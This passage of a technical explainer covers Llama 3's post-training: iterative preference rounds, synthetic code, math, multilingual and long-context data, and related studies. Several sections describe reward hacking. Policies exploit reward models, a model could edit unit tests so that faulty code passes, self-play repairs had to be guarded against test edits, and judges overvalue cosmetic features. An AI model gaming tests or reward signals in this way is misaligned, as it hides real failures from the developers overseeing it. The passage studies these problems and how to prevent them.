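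The gains were also larger on easy problems. The researchers trained the models on grade-school mathematics, then tested them on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Iterative DPO raised the overall score but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. The other two versions lowered the overall score.

Llama 3's loop was less closed than that of Wu and colleagues, who reused the same problems, continued training the same weights and collected no new human judgments. Meta added new prompts and human comparisons every round and probably didn't carry the weights over from the previous round.

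### Pooling the comparisons and restarting the policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested two choices that resemble Meta's. They ran four rounds of PPO on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled comparisons on 1,000 prompts in place of human annotators. The researchers used these labels to train a much smaller reward model, which supplied the reward for PPO.

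Training the small reward model on comparisons from all rounds gave the best policy, which seems to be mostly because there was more data. When Wolf and colleagues sampled the same amount of data from all rounds, the policy was only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone.

Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round was also the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights learned to exploit the reward model and did not recover. Their average score from the large reward model never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. Those policies improved steadily but did not catch up with fully restarted ones within four rounds.

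Even the best combination improved less after the third round, and the policy still exploited the reward model a little after the fourth. The results support Meta's choices, but they give little idea of how much those choices mattered for Llama 3. Pooling helped most when PPO had moved the policy by 50 to 200 nats of KL divergence, but choosing the best of 30 answers moves it by at most 2.43 nats.

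### When each round shapes the next

A policy can influence the next round by writing the answers that people compare and by serving as the reference model. Chen, He and colleagues analyzed both effects mathematically in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026). They worked mainly with IPO, a relative of DPO with a simpler exact solution, and found similar behavior for DPO.

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, and let $\mu_t$ be the distribution from which answers come in round $t$. With $\beta$ as the weight of the KL penalty, the next policy is

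$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(i)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{(P\mu_t)_i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $(P\mu_t)_i$ is how often answer $i$ beats a sampled answer. Two settings connect the rounds:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0.$$

The reference model stays the same in every round if $\alpha = 0$, and the latest policy becomes the reference if $\alpha = 1$. The other setting, $\lambda$, is the share of answers that come from the latest policy instead of a fixed source $\pi_0$.

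Suppose people prefer the landlord's short note to the long one 80% of the time, the model initially writes each half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The short note's win rate is 0.3 higher than the long one's, whatever mixture of the two they are compared with. One round therefore multiplies the short note's odds by $e^{0.3/0.5}$, or about 1.8. With $\alpha = 0$, the model writes the short note 65% of the time after every round. With $\alpha = 1$, the increases compound, and after six rounds the model writes it 97% of the time, though people still prefer the long note in one judgment out of five.

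Chen and colleagues proved that with $\alpha = 1$ and a sufficiently consistent ranking of the answers, the policy eventually gives only the top answer. A lower $\alpha$ prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come very close to it if $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$ is large.

Preferences can also form a cycle. People might prefer a short note to a friendly one, a friendly note to a detailed one, and a detailed note to a short one, perhaps because annotators care about different things. Suppose each preference holds with probability $1/2 + a$. An equal mix of the three styles is then unstable if

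$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1,$$

and the policy keeps drifting from one style to another. With $\alpha = 1$, this happens however small $a$ is, as long as some of the answers come from the latest policy.

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used human ratings to build 5,042 sets of preferences among four answers. Of these, 4,924 had a consistent ranking and 118 contained a cycle. Raising $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ made the policy more concentrated in the first group and generally made it swing more widely in the second. They calculated these results from the formula rather than running experiments on trained language models. They also picked a rating criterion at random for each pair of answers, so the count of 118 does not show how common cycles are in practice.

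Llama 3 doesn't correspond to a single value of $\alpha$. Restarting from the pre-trained checkpoint makes each round less dependent on the last. But the reference model for DPO was probably the round's SFT model, which had learned from answers that the previous model wrote. Each round therefore still depends partly on the last, even if its weights start afresh.

### Do traits grow from round to round?

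*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's quirks grow when its successors train on its output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

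In the SFT experiments, each cycle restarted from the initial model, so only the data carried over. Traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough examples, a trait could last for 20 cycles without growing. Amplification was rare and sensitive to small changes. Belief in luck grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated one of the successful runs ten times with different random seeds, none reproduced the growth. In the same test for sycophancy, five of the ten runs did. In a similar experiment that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

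When DPO training continued from the previous cycle's weights, traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so every cycle pushed in the same direction. Restarting from the initial model mostly prevented this growth. Traits still grew when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset, but they stopped growing after the second cycle.

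Amplification usually made the answers worse in other ways. One SFT model ended up replying almost entirely in lucky emojis. With DPO, sentences became very short, but the answers often stayed fairly coherent, so a developer might not notice the problem.

These results are encouraging for a recipe that restarts its weights. However, the datasets were small, the prompts had a single turn, and the researchers used only 12 test questions per trait. The SFT experiments also had no reward model choosing among answers, and that selection can amplify a trait through the data alone. Suppose one note in ten ends with an emoji, and the reward model always scores those notes highest. If Meta picks the best of 10 notes for each prompt, 65% of the training targets will end with an emoji. If the next model learns to use emojis at that rate, nearly all the targets in the next round will have one.

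A real reward model would have a weaker preference, but restarting the weights would not stop this process. The process may have contributed to the excess emojis in Meta's early rounds.

### How the final model compared with its competitors

In 2024, Meta had people compare the finished 405B model with GPT-4 (the 0125 version), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used about 7,000 prompts, roughly 60% of them hard, 30% medium and 10% easy. The single-turn prompts covered English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. The rest were conversations of 2 to 11 turns in English, reasoning and coding, in which the annotators judged only the last answer. Meta withheld the prompts from the teams training the model so that they could not tune it to the test.

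Annotators rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle. Meta counted an answer as the winner only if the annotator called it "better" or "much better", so a slight preference was not enough.

Llama 3 performed about as well as GPT-4, with differences within the margin of error for nearly all capabilities. It did better in multi-turn reasoning and coding, and worse in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Its results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were mixed. It matched GPT-4o on English prompts. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in English and matched it in the other languages, but did worse in coding and reasoning.

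Small differences could fall within the margin of error. If Meta divided the prompts equally among the nine categories, each category had about 780, and a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of at least ±3.5 percentage points.

Meta found that tone, structure and length strongly influenced the ratings, and it was optimizing for these in post-training, so a win could reflect a more appealing style as well as a more useful answer. Meta also warned that annotators' backgrounds and preferences can make such ratings inconsistent. But the ratings broadly agreed with its benchmark results, which do not depend on annotators' tastes in the same way.

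### Why the gain cannot be divided among the rounds

Meta did not publish scores for the model after each round, or results from a version trained with fewer rounds. The human evaluation covers only the finished model and compares it with models from other companies, which had different pre-training and data. It therefore can't show how much post-training added or how much each round contributed.

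Meta had published more about Llama 2's progress than about Llama 3's. By the third version after SFT, Llama 2's chat model beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by Meta's own reward models. Meta recognized that these scores might favor its model, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 2's advantage was smaller under GPT-4, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time.

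A similar chart for Llama 3 would show when the model improved but not why, because Meta changed the answers, the number of comparisons, the difficulty of the prompts and the data mix between rounds. To measure the effect of repetition, Meta would have to compare six rounds with a single round on the same annotation budget. The reward models' scores could not replace this test, because Meta trained a new reward model each round and the scores have no fixed zero.

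Llama 3's later rounds may have added less than the earlier ones, since gains in experiments on small models shrank after three to five iterations. But those experiments did not make the prompts harder as the models improved, and harder prompts could have kept Llama 3's later rounds useful.

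## Code and mathematics: data checked by execution and by answers

Meta's 8B and 70B models became significantly better at programming when Meta trained them on data from a larger, more capable model. The 405B model had no larger model to learn from, and training it on its own code did not help and could even make it worse. These findings explain much of how Meta built its training data for code, though *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no figures for either. In place of a larger model, Meta relied on checks such as parsers and tests, which can expose mistakes without a more capable model.

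Teacher models still help in newer methods. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a student model practiced fixing bugs planted in software while a teacher model attempted the same repairs. The student scored 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests work on real software projects. This was 2.8 points more than with practice alone.

### Why unchecked answers teach a model so little

Suppose a developer samples many answers from a model and trains it to imitate all of them. The average effect of the first training step is zero:

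$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Each answer appears in the data about as often as the model already writes it, so only the noise in a finite sample moves the weights. Now suppose the developer keeps only the answers that pass some check. The average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ passes}\big] = \nabla \log P_\theta(\text{pass} \mid x),$$

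and training makes the model more likely to pass. Whether it also becomes a better programmer depends on the check. Meta's rounds apparently restarted from the pre-trained checkpoint, which changes the argument slightly. Imitating the previous model's unchecked answers could then at best reproduce that model, including its errors.

An experiment in *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) fits this account. Qwen3-4B got worse on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, after training on its own unfiltered answers. When the model first judged its answers without running any code, then trained only on those it accepted, its scores rose from 45.1% to 49.0% on one version and from 37.5% to 41.9% on the other.

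But unchecked answers can sometimes help. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on their own unverified programs, and all six improved. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 12.7% to 16.2% on one version of LiveCodeBench, but only from 12.7% to 13.5% on another. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

The zero-average argument does not apply here because Zhang and colleagues changed the temperature and cut off improbable tokens when sampling, so the training data came from a different distribution from the model's own. They explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions only one token is right, such as the name of a variable, and training on the altered samples makes stray tokens there less likely. At others several continuations are reasonable, such as a loop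 or a recursive call, and the trained model can still produce any of them.

In an extreme test, the sampling temperature was so high that about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, but training on them still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score to 48.1%. The model can hardly have learned correct programming from that data, so the method seems to make existing knowledge easier to use. Meta does not report the sampling settings of its failed experiment, and the largest model in this study had 30 billion parameters, so both results may be right.

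### The code expert

Meta also built a code expert to supply better code. It branched the expert off the main pre-training run and continued pre-training on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code, compared with 17% for the main model. In the last several thousand steps, Meta used high-quality code from whole repositories and extended the context to 16,000 tokens, enough to fit several files of a project. It then post-trained the expert in much the same way as Llama 3, but with SFT and DPO data mainly about code.

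The expert produced better programs for annotators to compare and generated the candidate answers when Meta did rejection sampling on coding prompts. Both the expert and Llama 3 also generated synthetic data. The expert's extra pre-training could thus benefit the main model through data, without any transfer of weights. All of this was new for Meta. Scialom told Latent Space that his team had collected no code or reasoning annotations for Llama 2. Meta doesn't say how large the expert was or how much it improved the data.

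### One function's way through the checks

Meta saw four main problems with its models' code: they had trouble following instructions, made syntax errors, wrote programs that did the wrong thing, and struggled to fix bugs. Human annotators could in theory have supplied the remedy. Synthetic data was cheaper and easier to scale, and did not depend on the annotators' expertise. For the largest part of it that relied on running code, Meta used this process:

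1. Take a random snippet of real code and have the model write a programming problem inspired by it. The variety of snippets leads to a variety of topics, including rare ones.
2. Have Llama 3 solve the problem in a given language. Meta got better solutions by adding general rules of good programming to the prompt, and found it helpful to make the model explain its thinking in comments.
3. Run a parser and a linter, a program that finds likely mistakes such as uninitialized variables without running the code.
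4. Have the model write unit tests, each of which compares the program's output for some input with an expected output. Run them with the solution in an isolated environment.
5. If any check fails, show the model the problem, its faulty solution and the error messages, and have it revise.
6. Keep only the dialogues that pass every check.

Suppose a snippet from billing software leads to this problem: divide a water bill, in whole cents, as evenly as possible among a building's tenants. The model's first solution is

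```python
def split_bill(cents, tenants):
    # Give every tenant an equal share.
    return [math.floor(cents / tenants)] * tenants
```

The linter reports that the code uses `math` without importing it. The model switches to Python's integer division, `cents // tenants`, and the code now passes the parser and the linter. But one of the unit tests divides 1,000 cents among three tenants and requires the shares to add up to 1,000. Each tenant pays 333 cents, so the total is 999 and the test fails. After seeing the error, the model writes

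```python
def split_bill(cents, tenants):
    # Hand out the leftover cents one at a time.
    share, left = divmod(cents, tenants)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (tenants - left)
```

The tenants now pay 334, 333 and 333 cents, and the dialogue goes into the dataset.

Meta generated about one million dialogues this way. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected, which Meta takes as a sign that the model learned from the feedback. The figure shows that the model could often use an error message to repair its code, but not how much better it became at writing correct code the first time, which depends on the fine-tuning that followed.

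### When the tests are wrong

When a solution failed a unit test, Meta allowed the model to change either the solution or the test. In the example, the model could have changed the expected total from 1,000 to 999, and the faulty function would then have passed every check and become a training target. Banning test edits would make some correct functions fail, because the model also writes wrong tests. Meta says its checks only approximate correctness, and it does not report how many of the corrected 20% involved a changed test.

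*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well Llama 3.1 8B writes programs and tests. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, its programs passed the official tests for 38.6% of the exercises. The tests it wrote accepted the official solution for only 18.6%, which rose to 31.4% when the model reasoned step by step and took a majority vote on each expected output. But using even these better tests to choose among several programs lowered the share of correct programs from 38.6% to 35.0%. The 405B model presumably writes better tests, though Meta has published no such measurement.

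Tests can also be too easy. If the correct output for every test is "True", a function that always returns "True" will pass, so Lin and colleagues picked tests with varied outputs. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes unreliable model-written tests as a general obstacle to self-improvement.

Models can learn to write better tests. Lin and colleagues trained the 8B model for three rounds to write both code and tests, using SFT on programs and tests that agreed and DPO on pairs of passing and failing ones. Its code score on LiveCodeBench rose from 18.2% to 27.2%, and its accuracy in predicting the right output for a test rose from 20.1% to 41.5%. Its code score on MBPP rose much less, from 38.6% to 41.0%. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write tests supplied the reward for a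 14-billion-parameter model, which improved about as much as it did with ground-truth labels.

In a different setting, researchers mostly from Meta later prevented a model from passing tests by editing them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model both plant bugs in real software and repair them. When the model plants a bug, it also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. When it repairs a bug, it sees what those tests required. The system restores the original test files before scoring a repair, so changing them doesn't help the model. It also deletes the project's version history, where the model could otherwise look up the original code.

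The model earns the most for planting bugs that it can repair only occasionally. If a share $s$ of the repair attempts succeed, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1, \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \end{cases}$$

and an invalid bug earns −1. This training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It also did better than training on issue descriptions and tests written or curated by people.

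### What a wrong program costs

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much harm wrong programs do in a dataset like Meta's. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems, along with a fixed set of reference solutions, and varied how many of the 1,300 were correct. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 20.4% of the test problems. The gain from fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the share of the model's solutions that were correct: 7.4 percentage points when all were correct, 3.6 when half were, and 1.9 when a quarter were.

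Wrongly rejecting good programs did almost no harm. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced a quarter of the programs with wrong ones for the same problems, which lowered the score by 1.6 points. They then withheld three quarters of the correct programs for every problem and filled the places with the remaining correct ones, which changed the score by 0.03 points, far less than the margin of error. This suggests that Meta could have discarded every dialogue in which the model changed a test, as long as it sampled enough solutions to keep each problem in the data.

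The advice applies to fine-tuning on selected answers, which is how Meta used its checks. In reinforcement learning, a check that rejects a correct program also trains the model to avoid writing it. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, wrong rejections appeared to be at least as harmful as wrong acceptances.

Sampling more programs did not make up for a weak check either. Drawing 32 candidates per problem instead of 8 added 1.6 points when programs had to pass all the tests. It made no clear difference when the check accepted programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all.

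### Translation and backtranslation

Llama 3 was worse at less common programming languages such as TypeScript and PHP than at Python and C++, because its training data contained less code in them. Meta had Llama 3 translate programs from common languages into rarer ones, then parsed, compiled and ran the results to check them. According to Meta, this significantly improved scores on MultiPL-E, a benchmark of Python exercises translated into other languages.

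The gap remained in the finished 405B model, which scored 89.0% in Python on HumanEval, another set of short Python exercises. On the translated version, it scored 82.0% in C++ and 76.4% in PHP, but 57.6% in shell scripts and 54.4% in C#. Meta lists shell scripting, but not C#, among its priority languages for Llama 3.

Running a program is a poor test of its documentation. For documentation, explanations and debugging, Meta used backtranslation, which starts from real code in the pre-training data. For example, Llama 3 wrote an explanation of the code, tried to rebuild the code from the explanation alone, and scored how faithful the result was to the original. Meta kept the examples with the highest scores.

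If Llama 3 explained the corrected billing function as "divides the bill equally among the tenants", a program rebuilt from that explanation would probably lose the leftover cent again, and the low score would reveal the omission. But an explanation that simply restates every line can score well because it is easy to turn back into code, even though it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the function is for.

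Backtranslation produced about 1.2 million dialogues. Meta reports over 2.7 million synthetic code examples in total, so roughly half a million remain after subtracting these and the million dialogues with execution feedback. Much of that remainder may be translated programs, for which Meta gives no separate figure.

### A filter that removed the hard prompts

Answers from rejection sampling are harder to check by execution because they mix code with ordinary text, and the user may have asked for pseudocode or a change to a few lines of a program. Meta again relied on system prompts and a judge for these answers. The system prompts asked for qualities such as readability and thorough documentation. In one of Meta's examples, the function written without such a prompt stores every intermediate result in a list, while the one written with it keeps only the last two and has helpful comments.

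Earlier versions of Llama 3 then gave each answer one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only the answers that earned both. This strict filter at first lowered benchmark scores because it removed too many hard prompts. Suppose half the prompts are hard, and the judge accepts 90% of the answers to easy prompts but only 30% of those to hard ones. The hard share of the data then falls from 50% to 25%.

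Rejection sampling makes this worse because it keeps one answer per prompt, so rejecting that answer also removes the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that rejecting answers was harmless only when every problem stayed in the data. To address this, Meta revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they met the judge's criteria, and it reports that the resulting balance of quality and difficulty gave the best performance.

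Revising an answer until a judge approves it can also produce answers that only look good to the judge. Zhou and colleagues found that a GPT-5.5 judge of computer games scored a game's art 1.8 times as high when images replaced plain colored rectangles, though the code stayed the same. Randomly chosen images raised the score as much as relevant ones. A judge of code could similarly overvalue tidy comments.

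### Mathematics: right answers and sound steps

Mathematical solutions can be checked against the final answer, much as code is checked with unit tests. Meta first needed suitable problems, which become scarcer as difficulty rises. It turned mathematical text from the pre-training data into questions and answers. It also made a taxonomy of mathematical skills and asked people to write prompts for the skills the model was bad at.

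Llama 3 then generated several step-by-step solutions to each problem, and Meta kept those with the correct final answer. Meta also used Llama 3 to check whether each solution was valid, because invalid reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. For example, a model could simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. That answer is correct, but crossing out both threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

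Meta therefore trained two kinds of reward model to filter out faulty reasoning. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, while a stepwise one scores each step and could reject the step that crosses out the sixes. For harder problems, Meta used the stepwise scores to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a solution step by step, trying several continuations and exploring the promising ones most.

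Suppose a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 32 tries on average, so finding a correct solution takes an average of 160 steps if every attempt runs to the end. With a perfect judge of each step, the model could retry a wrong step immediately and would need 10 steps on average. Real stepwise reward models make mistakes, so the actual saving is smaller.

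Meta also had Llama 3 solve problems with a mixture of text and Python code, and discarded solutions when running the code showed that the reasoning was invalid. Scialom described a more ambitious version for future models. A model could predict a result, check it with a calculator or a search engine, and train on the cases it got wrong, so that it learned something that was not already in its weights.

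Finally, Meta prompted Llama 3 to correct incorrect solutions and used the corrections as training data. The model had been told that there was a mistake, and this feedback matters. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, and that their answers can even get worse when they try.

Self-verification works better when it is strict. Lee and Liang had Qwen3-4B check each mathematical solution in three ways: it guessed the question from the solution and compared it with the real one, then checked the facts and logic, and then judged correctness. It repeated each check five times and accepted only solutions that passed every time. Training on these solutions raised its average score on two competitions by 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 when it judged only correctness. Verification can also be trained directly.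 *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that such training made even small models much better at judging their own solutions and let them solve problems with far fewer tokens.

### Scores before and after post-training

The table shows the percentage of exercises that each model solved on its first attempt, with Meta's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | HumanEval, pre-trained | HumanEval, post-trained | MBPP, pre-trained | MBPP, post-trained |
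|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 37.2 ± 7.4 | 72.6 ± 6.8 | 47.6 ± 4.4 | 60.8 ± 4.3 |
| 70B | 58.5 ± 7.5 | 80.5 ± 6.1 | 66.2 ± 4.1 | 75.4 ± 3.8 |
| 405B | 61.0 ± 7.5 | 89.0 ± 4.8 | 73.4 ± 3.9 | 78.8 ± 3.6 |

HumanEval has only 164 exercises, so the intervals are wide. Meta calculated them as

$$\pm\, 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}},$$

where $S$ is the score as a fraction and $N$ the number of exercises. The 405B model went from 100 solved exercises to 146, a gain far too large to be chance. Before post-training, its lead over the 70B model was just four exercises.

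The gains on MBPP are much smaller, and for the 405B model the confidence intervals before and after post-training overlap. Some of the improvement on HumanEval may therefore come from learning to present answers in the expected form rather than from better programming. HumanEval's tests also miss some errors. The 405B model scored 82.3% on HumanEval+, which adds more tests to the same exercises, so about 11 of the 146 programs that passed HumanEval failed the stricter tests.

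Meta could not estimate how much the models benefited on HumanEval and MBPP from having seen similar exercises in pre-training. Short stretches of text from the two benchmarks overlapped so much with the pre-training data that Meta's method could not separate clean exercises from contaminated ones.

The mathematics scores are easier to trust as far as contamination is concerned. Meta classed only 1% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, as contaminated and found no benefit from the overlap. On MATH, the 8B model rose from 20.3% to 51.9%, the 70B from 41.4% to 68.0% and the 405B from 53.8% to 73.8%. On grade-school problems, the 8B model rose from 57.2% to 84.5% and the 405B from 89.0% to 96.8%. The smallest model gained the most on both tests, which fits with learning from a stronger teacher, though it also had the most room to improve.

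## Multilingual and long-document data

A program can run code and compare final answers, but it can't judge whether a Thai sentence sounds natural or whether a summary of a long report omits something important. Meta could ask native speakers to judge text in languages other than English. Asking people to judge responses about long documents was impractical because reading the documents is so tedious, so Meta relied mostly on synthetic data for them.

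### The multilingual expert

Llama 3.1 supports English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Only about 8% of the tokens in its pre-training mix were multilingual, so Meta trained a multilingual expert. It built this model much as it built its code expert, but continued pre-training on a mix with 90% multilingual tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't give the expert's size or the number of tokens used to train it.

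Meta used its multilingual expert to write better non-English answers for annotators to work on. It used this expert only until the main model had finished pre-training, but used its code expert throughout the later rounds. Meta increased the share of non-English text during pre-training, so the pre-trained model may have been good enough to replace the multilingual expert.

### Where the examples came from

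Multilingual examples make up 3.01% of the SFT data. The last column of the table assumes that Meta's percentages count examples.

| Source | Share of multilingual data | Share of all SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Data from other language tasks | 44.2% | 1.33% |
| Translated reasoning problems | 34.6% | 1.04% |
| Rejection-sampled answers | 18.8% | 0.57% |
| Human annotation | 2.4% | 0.07% |

The largest source includes parallel texts, which give the same passage in two languages. Meta removed poor pairs with automatic filters for language and translation quality. It then used templates to turn the rest into conversations that resemble real ones about translation or language learning. For example, a pair of English and Spanish sentences about a water outage could become a landlord's question about how to tell his tenants about it in Spanish, followed by the answer.

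Meta tried to avoid machine-translated training data. Translations often have a stilted style, known as translationese, that follows the wording of the original. They can also introduce biases involving names, gender and culture. For example, "the plumber" has no gender in English, but a Spanish translation has to specify one, and a translation program may always choose the masculine. Even when translated perfectly, English prompts reflect what English speakers think to ask, and Meta wanted to include tasks from other cultures too.

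Meta made one exception, for its synthetic mathematics problems. Their language is simple, and Meta found few or no quality problems in the translations. These problems supply more than a third of the multilingual data. Meta reports strong gains from them on MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics in several languages.

### Sampling answers in other languages

For the annotators' prompts, Meta used rejection sampling with a few changes. In early rounds, it chose the sampling temperature at random between 0.2 and 1 to get varied answers. High temperatures produced some creative answers, but also unnatural switches between languages. In the last round, Meta fixed the temperature at 0.6.

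Temperature $T$ changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a Spanish answer has 50 points at which the model gives the right Spanish word a probability of 98% and an English word 2%. At a temperature of 1, 64% of answers will contain at least one English word. At 0.6, the chance of an English word at each point falls to 0.15%, and only 7% of answers will contain one. At 0.2, English words almost disappear, but the answers become so similar that picking the one with the highest reward-model score gains little.

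Before the reward model scored the answers, Meta checked that each one matched the prompt's language and script. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, for example, and someone who asks "paani kab band hoga?" (when will the water be off?) should not get a reply in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. A separate check makes sense because the reward model was trained mostly on English comparisons and could easily give its top score to a well-written answer in the wrong language.

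### Results in 2024

The table compares MGSM with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Meta translated MMLU into the seven supported languages other than English.

| Model | MGSM | MMLU, seven languages | MMLU, English | Drop from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 58.6 | 69.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.9 | 78.2 | 83.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 405B | 91.6 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 4.1 |
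| GPT-4 | 85.9 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 85.5 | 89.1 | 3.6 |

The smallest model's scores drop the most from English to other languages. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, because Meta translated the questions and answers with Google Translate.

Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 on both multilingual tests, but human raters preferred GPT-4's answers in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. This may be because Llama 3's multilingual training data prepared it better for tests than for conversation. Nearly 79% of the examples were translated reasoning problems or came from existing datasets, and only about 21% started from open-ended prompts that Meta's annotators wrote.

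### Why long documents needed their own data

At the end of pre-training, Meta extended the 405B model's context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens. It moved to the next length only when the model's scores on short tasks had recovered and the model could find a piece of information (a "needle") hidden anywhere in a long text.

When Meta applied its existing supervised fine-tuning recipe, which had only short examples, the model's long-context abilities regressed significantly. Meta doesn't say by how much or on which tests. To prevent this, Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to generate three kinds of long examples.

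To create question-answering data, Meta split long documents into chunks of 8,000 tokens and had a model write questions and answers about randomly chosen chunks. This model only had to process a short text. In training, the whole document served as the context, so the model being trained had to find the relevant passage among as many as 16 chunks.

The method can go wrong when one part of a document changes the meaning of another. Suppose the third chunk of a lease divides the water bill equally among tenants, and an amendment in the fourteenth divides it by floor area. A model that has seen only the third chunk will answer "equally", and this becomes the training target for the whole lease. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, adapted the method in a way that should help. They still based questions on a random segment, but had an agent answer them from the full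 document, using retrieval, chunk-by-chunk reading and step-by-step reasoning.

To create summarization data, Meta split long documents into chunks, had its strongest model with an 8,000-token window summarize each chunk, and then had it summarize the summaries. Each training example paired the full document with the final summary. Meta also used the summaries to write questions that require understanding the whole document. The final summary cannot recover details that the chunk summaries left out.

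For the code data, Meta used the import statements in Python repositories to find files that at least five other files depended on. It removed one of these files and asked the model which files had depended on it and what the missing code was. This data is easier to trust because the import statements contain the answer to the first question and the removed file is one possible answer to the second.

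Meta sorted the examples into lengths of 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, so that it could target particular lengths.

### What 0.1% means

Meta found that adding 0.1% of long synthetic data to the short data gave the best results across short and long tasks. This sounds like almost nothing, but the percentage counts examples. Long examples make up 0.11% of the SFT data and average 38,136 tokens, while the average over all examples is 846. Their share of the tokens is therefore

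$$\frac{0.0011 \times 38{,}136}{846} \approx 5\%.$$

About one in 900 examples is long, but these examples contain one in 20 tokens. Most of those tokens are context, so long examples supply only about 0.3% of the answer tokens that enter the loss. Each answer token in a long example can still teach the model to look for information tens of thousands of tokens back.

### Short preference pairs

Meta used only short preference pairs for DPO and found that this did not harm long-context performance, provided the SFT model was already good at long tasks. Meta suspects this is because DPO takes fewer optimizer steps than SFT, which gives the model less opportunity to lose what it has learned. It published no test of this explanation, such as a longer DPO run on the same pairs.

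Later results suggest that training on short pairs can even improve performance on long inputs. Yang and colleagues used a method similar to DPO on pairs of at most 8,192 tokens. Scores on LongBench-Chat, a test with long inputs, rose from 7.32 to 8.08 for their 7B model and from 8.56 to 8.76 for their 14B model. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 3-billion-parameter model from AMD, also reports improvement on long tasks after DPO with a limit of 2,000 tokens. A small number of steps might explain why DPO does no harm, but not why it helps. Perhaps the pairs teach habits that are useful at any length, such as answering the question directly.

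The model in Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) got worse at long-context tests such as RULER during post-training, which included a variant of DPO. Hugging Face traced the decline to an earlier stage of training on reasoning, and noted that its preference data also had no examples longer than 24,000 tokens. It recovered the base model's RULER score at lengths up to 128,000 tokens by averaging model weights, with 90% from the preference-trained model and 10% from an earlier checkpoint.

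*SoLoPO* proposes getting more from short pairs by adding a second objective to ordinary preference training on short contexts. This objective encourages the model to give an answer the same reward score whether the context is short or long.

### Does fine-tuning need long examples at all?

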